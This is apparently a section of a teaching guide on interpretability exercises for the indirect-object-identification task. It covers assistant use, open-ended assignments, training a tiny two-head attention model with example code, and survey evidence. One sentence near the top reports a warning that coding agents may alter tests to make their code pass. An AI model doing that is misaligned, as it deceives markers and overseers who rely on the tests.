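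Banning AI coding assistants is probably not the best response. ARENA used to advise students to do the exercises without GitHub Copilot so that they would understand details such as the matrix multiplications in attention. In *New ARENA material*, a 2026 announcement, McDougall now leans towards letting more people use language models to move faster and do only selected exercises themselves. He also warns that coding agents may change the tests to make their code pass, so markers should run their own copy of the tests.

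It is worth having students work through the A B C A example and choose the prompt pairs without help, because mistakes in either lead to wrong conclusions later. An assistant can write the plotting code. Five minutes of questions about why a particular cell is 0 should then show whether the student understands the experiment.

### Tasks without a published answer

The simplest option is to give each group a different sentence template. The group predicts which heads will still matter, writes down a result that would disprove the prediction, and only then runs the patches. Teachers can take ideas from the agent in *Pitfalls*, which tried replacing "gave" with "talked to" and the people with companies. Marks should go to the prediction, the controls and the revision, since nobody knows the right answer in advance.

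Another option is a GPT-2 small model retrained from a different seed. Such models can do the task equally well using different heads, so the published head numbers won't help students. The procedure stays the same, and students can reuse their code.

Northeastern University students choose their own concept and map how the model computes it. In the class exercise on puns, they have 15 minutes to form a hypothesis before they run anything, which gives the marker something to compare with the results. Open-ended projects are riskier because a group may find nothing it can interpret, so the instructions should say that such a result can still earn a good mark.

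Teachers can also ask students to explain a failure. In one of ARENA's newer exercises, students investigate why a steering experiment (an attempt to change a model's behaviour by editing its activations) didn't work. For IOI, a teacher could supply a path patching function with one of the errors described earlier and ask which result reveals the error.

### Training a two-head model on the task

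Students can also train their own model. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduces the task to sequences such as "John Mary John", for which the correct answer is "Mary". The model has one layer with two attention heads, and no MLPs or layer norm. Its vocabulary is six names and two special tokens, and its residual stream has eight dimensions. It reached 100% accuracy, while a model with a single head gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5.

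Two heads can solve the task with simple arithmetic. In this hand-made version, one head copies both opening names and the other subtracts the name at S2:

| Contribution | Mary | John | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head, reading both opening names | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Second head, reading S2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A single head that attends by position can't both copy names and subtract them, because it has only one OV circuit. If that circuit copies names, "John" scores at least as high as "Mary". If it subtracts them, names that aren't in the prompt score highest.

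The trained model splits the task between its heads in a similar way. The first head's output points mostly towards the sum of the two names, and the second head's output points mostly towards the correct name minus the wrong one. Adding the two outputs strengthens the correct name and largely cancels the other. A model trained without position embeddings reached only about 70%.

This code trains a similar model. The 2,000 steps are a starting point, and some seeds may need more:

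```
import itertools, torch
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer, HookedTransformerConfig

torch.set_grad_enabled(True)              # earlier exercises turn this off
BOS, MID = 6, 7
data = torch.tensor([[BOS, a, b, s, MID]
    for a, b in itertools.permutations(range(6), 2) for s in (a, b)])
answer = data[:, 1] + data[:, 2] - data[:, 3]

small = HookedTransformer(HookedTransformerConfig(
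    n_layers=1, n_heads=2, d_model=8, d_head=4, n_ctx=5, d_vocab=8,
    attn_only=True, normalization_type=None, seed=0, device="cpu"))
opt = torch.optim.AdamW(small.parameters(), lr=0.1, weight_decay=0.01)
sched = torch.optim.lr_scheduler.OneCycleLR(opt, 0.1, total_steps=2000)
for _ in range(2000):
    loss = torch.nn.functional.cross_entropy(small(data)[:, -1], answer)
    opt.zero_grad(); loss.backward(); opt.step(); sched.step()

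pair = torch.tensor([[BOS, 0, 1, 0, MID], [BOS, 0, 1, 1, MID]])
_, cache = small.run_with_cache(pair)
A = cache["pattern", 0][:, :, -1]         # [prompt, head, source]
print(A[:, :, 1] / A[:, :, 2])
```

The model has only a few hundred weights, so it should train on an ordinary laptop. A student can then investigate several questions the paper leaves open.

Adhikari says the second head attends to S2 and to whichever opening name doesn't repeat, and the last line of code tests this. In a one-layer model, the scores for the two opening names don't depend on S2. Softmax divides the exponentials of both scores by the same total, so the ratio of the two weights must be the same whichever name repeats, and the two printed rows should match. The published pattern is an average over many name pairs, and it can arise if the head scores some names higher than others wherever they appear.

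The accuracy figure also needs checking, because every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences and the model may have memorised some of them. A student can leave out every sequence with one particular pair of names, retrain the model and test it on the omitted sequences.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, then removed the first layer's output from the second head's queries, keys or values. Accuracy fell by about 100, 27 and 93 percentage points respectively. Yet the abstract, including in the conference version (Adhikari, 2026), describes the composition as working "primarily through query-key interactions". Asking students whether that phrase fits the three numbers quickly tests whether they can tell Q-, K- and V-composition apart. Students who replicate the plots should also know that the text appears to swap the labels of its two templates.

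Each student can train a different small model and check every weight. But these models can't replace GPT-2 small in a course, because they don't have to handle grammar or perform other tasks, and students can't infer from their solutions how GPT-2 works.

### Evidence on learning

There is little evidence on how well any of these assignments work. The largest source is ARENA's surveys of its participants. The summer 2026 cohort estimated that they would have needed 2.4 weeks to learn the interpretability week's material on their own, compared with 3.2 and 3.5 weeks for the previous two cohorts. Better AI assistants or differences between the cohorts could explain the fall.

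These figures cover the whole week, so they don't separate out IOI or any single exercise. The surveys have no comparison group and don't test whether participants can analyse an unfamiliar circuit. McDougall's advice on exercises comes from experience rather than a comparison of teaching methods, and the ten-person PatchLens trial mainly tested the tool.

A teacher could collect better evidence with little effort. Before and after the course, students would get an unfamiliar pair of prompts and a heatmap, and write down what the result supports and what they would test next. Someone who doesn't know which answers came first would then mark them with the criteria above, and the scores would show whether students' reasoning had improved. To compare two assignments, the teacher could give each to a randomly chosen half of the class.
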